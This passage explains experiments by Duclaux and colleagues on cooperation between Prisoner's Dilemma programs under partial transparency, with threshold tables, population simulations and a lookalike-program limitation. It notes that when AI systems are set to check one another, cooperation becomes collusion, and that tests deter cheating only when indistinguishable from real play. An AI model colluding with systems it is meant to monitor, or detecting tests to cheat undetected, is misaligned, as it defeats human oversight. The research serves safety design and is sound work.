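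A player has undetectable deviations if, whatever action it wants to take, it can replace its program with one that takes that action and leaves the other player with the same belief. If both players can do this, the equilibria without random choices lead to the same outcomes as those of the original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect. This can happen even if each side learns a good deal about the other, such as its program's length, author and replies to a thousand test messages. Duclaux and colleagues note that tests deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish them from the real interaction.

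### Cooperation on partial information

Between these extremes, a program can learn something useful without learning everything. Duclaux and colleagues studied this range using eight programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. One, DUPOC, defects unless it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. Others always cooperate, always defect, or simulate how the opponent treats one of those constant programs. Each player got 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got −1. With these payoffs, the threshold for trusting a partner who would otherwise defect is again one third.

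The experimenters blurred each program's identity by spreading the opponent's belief over similar programs. If *d* is the distance between two programs and *b* is the amount of blur, a program at distance *d* receives belief in proportion to

$$e^{-d/b}.$$

The behavioural distance between two programs is the number of opponents against which they act differently. The syntactic distance is the number of changes needed to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

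To compare the two, they defined transparency as the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is three bits, so a transparency of 0.48 leaves about 1.56 bits, roughly the uncertainty among three equally likely programs.

Each program also had a caution level, α. It considered how its original version would treat each program the opponent might be, and cooperated if the programs that deserved cooperation had a combined probability of at least α. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

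| Caution α | Signal based on behaviour | Signal based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Moderately cautious programs could cooperate while still quite unsure whom they faced, but programs that required certainty could cooperate only with full transparency. For the same amount of information, less cautious programs needed less transparency to cooperate when signals were based on code, while more cautious programs did better with signals based on behaviour.

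Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so the experimenters also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. With behavioural signals and α = 0.8, the outcome changed abruptly from defection in every population at a transparency of 0.47 to full cooperation in every population at 0.48. In a few narrow ranges below that threshold, four kinds of program instead replaced one another in an endless cycle, and pairs cooperated about a fifth of the time.

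With full transparency, all 1,000 simulated populations became fully cooperative. In most of them, DUPOC survived alongside an unconditional cooperator and a program that copies how its opponent treats unconditional cooperators. Those two programs depend on DUPOC. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use DUPOC at least a ninth of the time, because a population of unconditional cooperators would be easy to exploit.

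More cooperation isn't always welcome. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned with AI systems that people assign to check one another, where cooperation would be collusion. Someone designing such an arrangement might want to keep transparency below the threshold.

The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on an unsolved question in logic. Some programs cooperate only because a proof search fails, and nobody knows whether a short proof of that failure exists. The table assumes that no such proof exists. If one does, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but cautious programs can also cooperate in some ranges of low transparency, so there is no longer a single threshold.

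A more serious limitation for a verifier is that no program in the experiment was designed to look like another. The blur was the same for every program, and the belief always gave more weight to programs close to the real one. Suppose we add a ninth program that defects but produces the same signal as DUPOC, and that the signals identify the other seven perfectly. Transparency is then about 0.93, higher than every threshold in the table except the one in the last row. Yet two DUPOC programs can no longer sustain cooperation, because either player could switch to the lookalike unnoticed.
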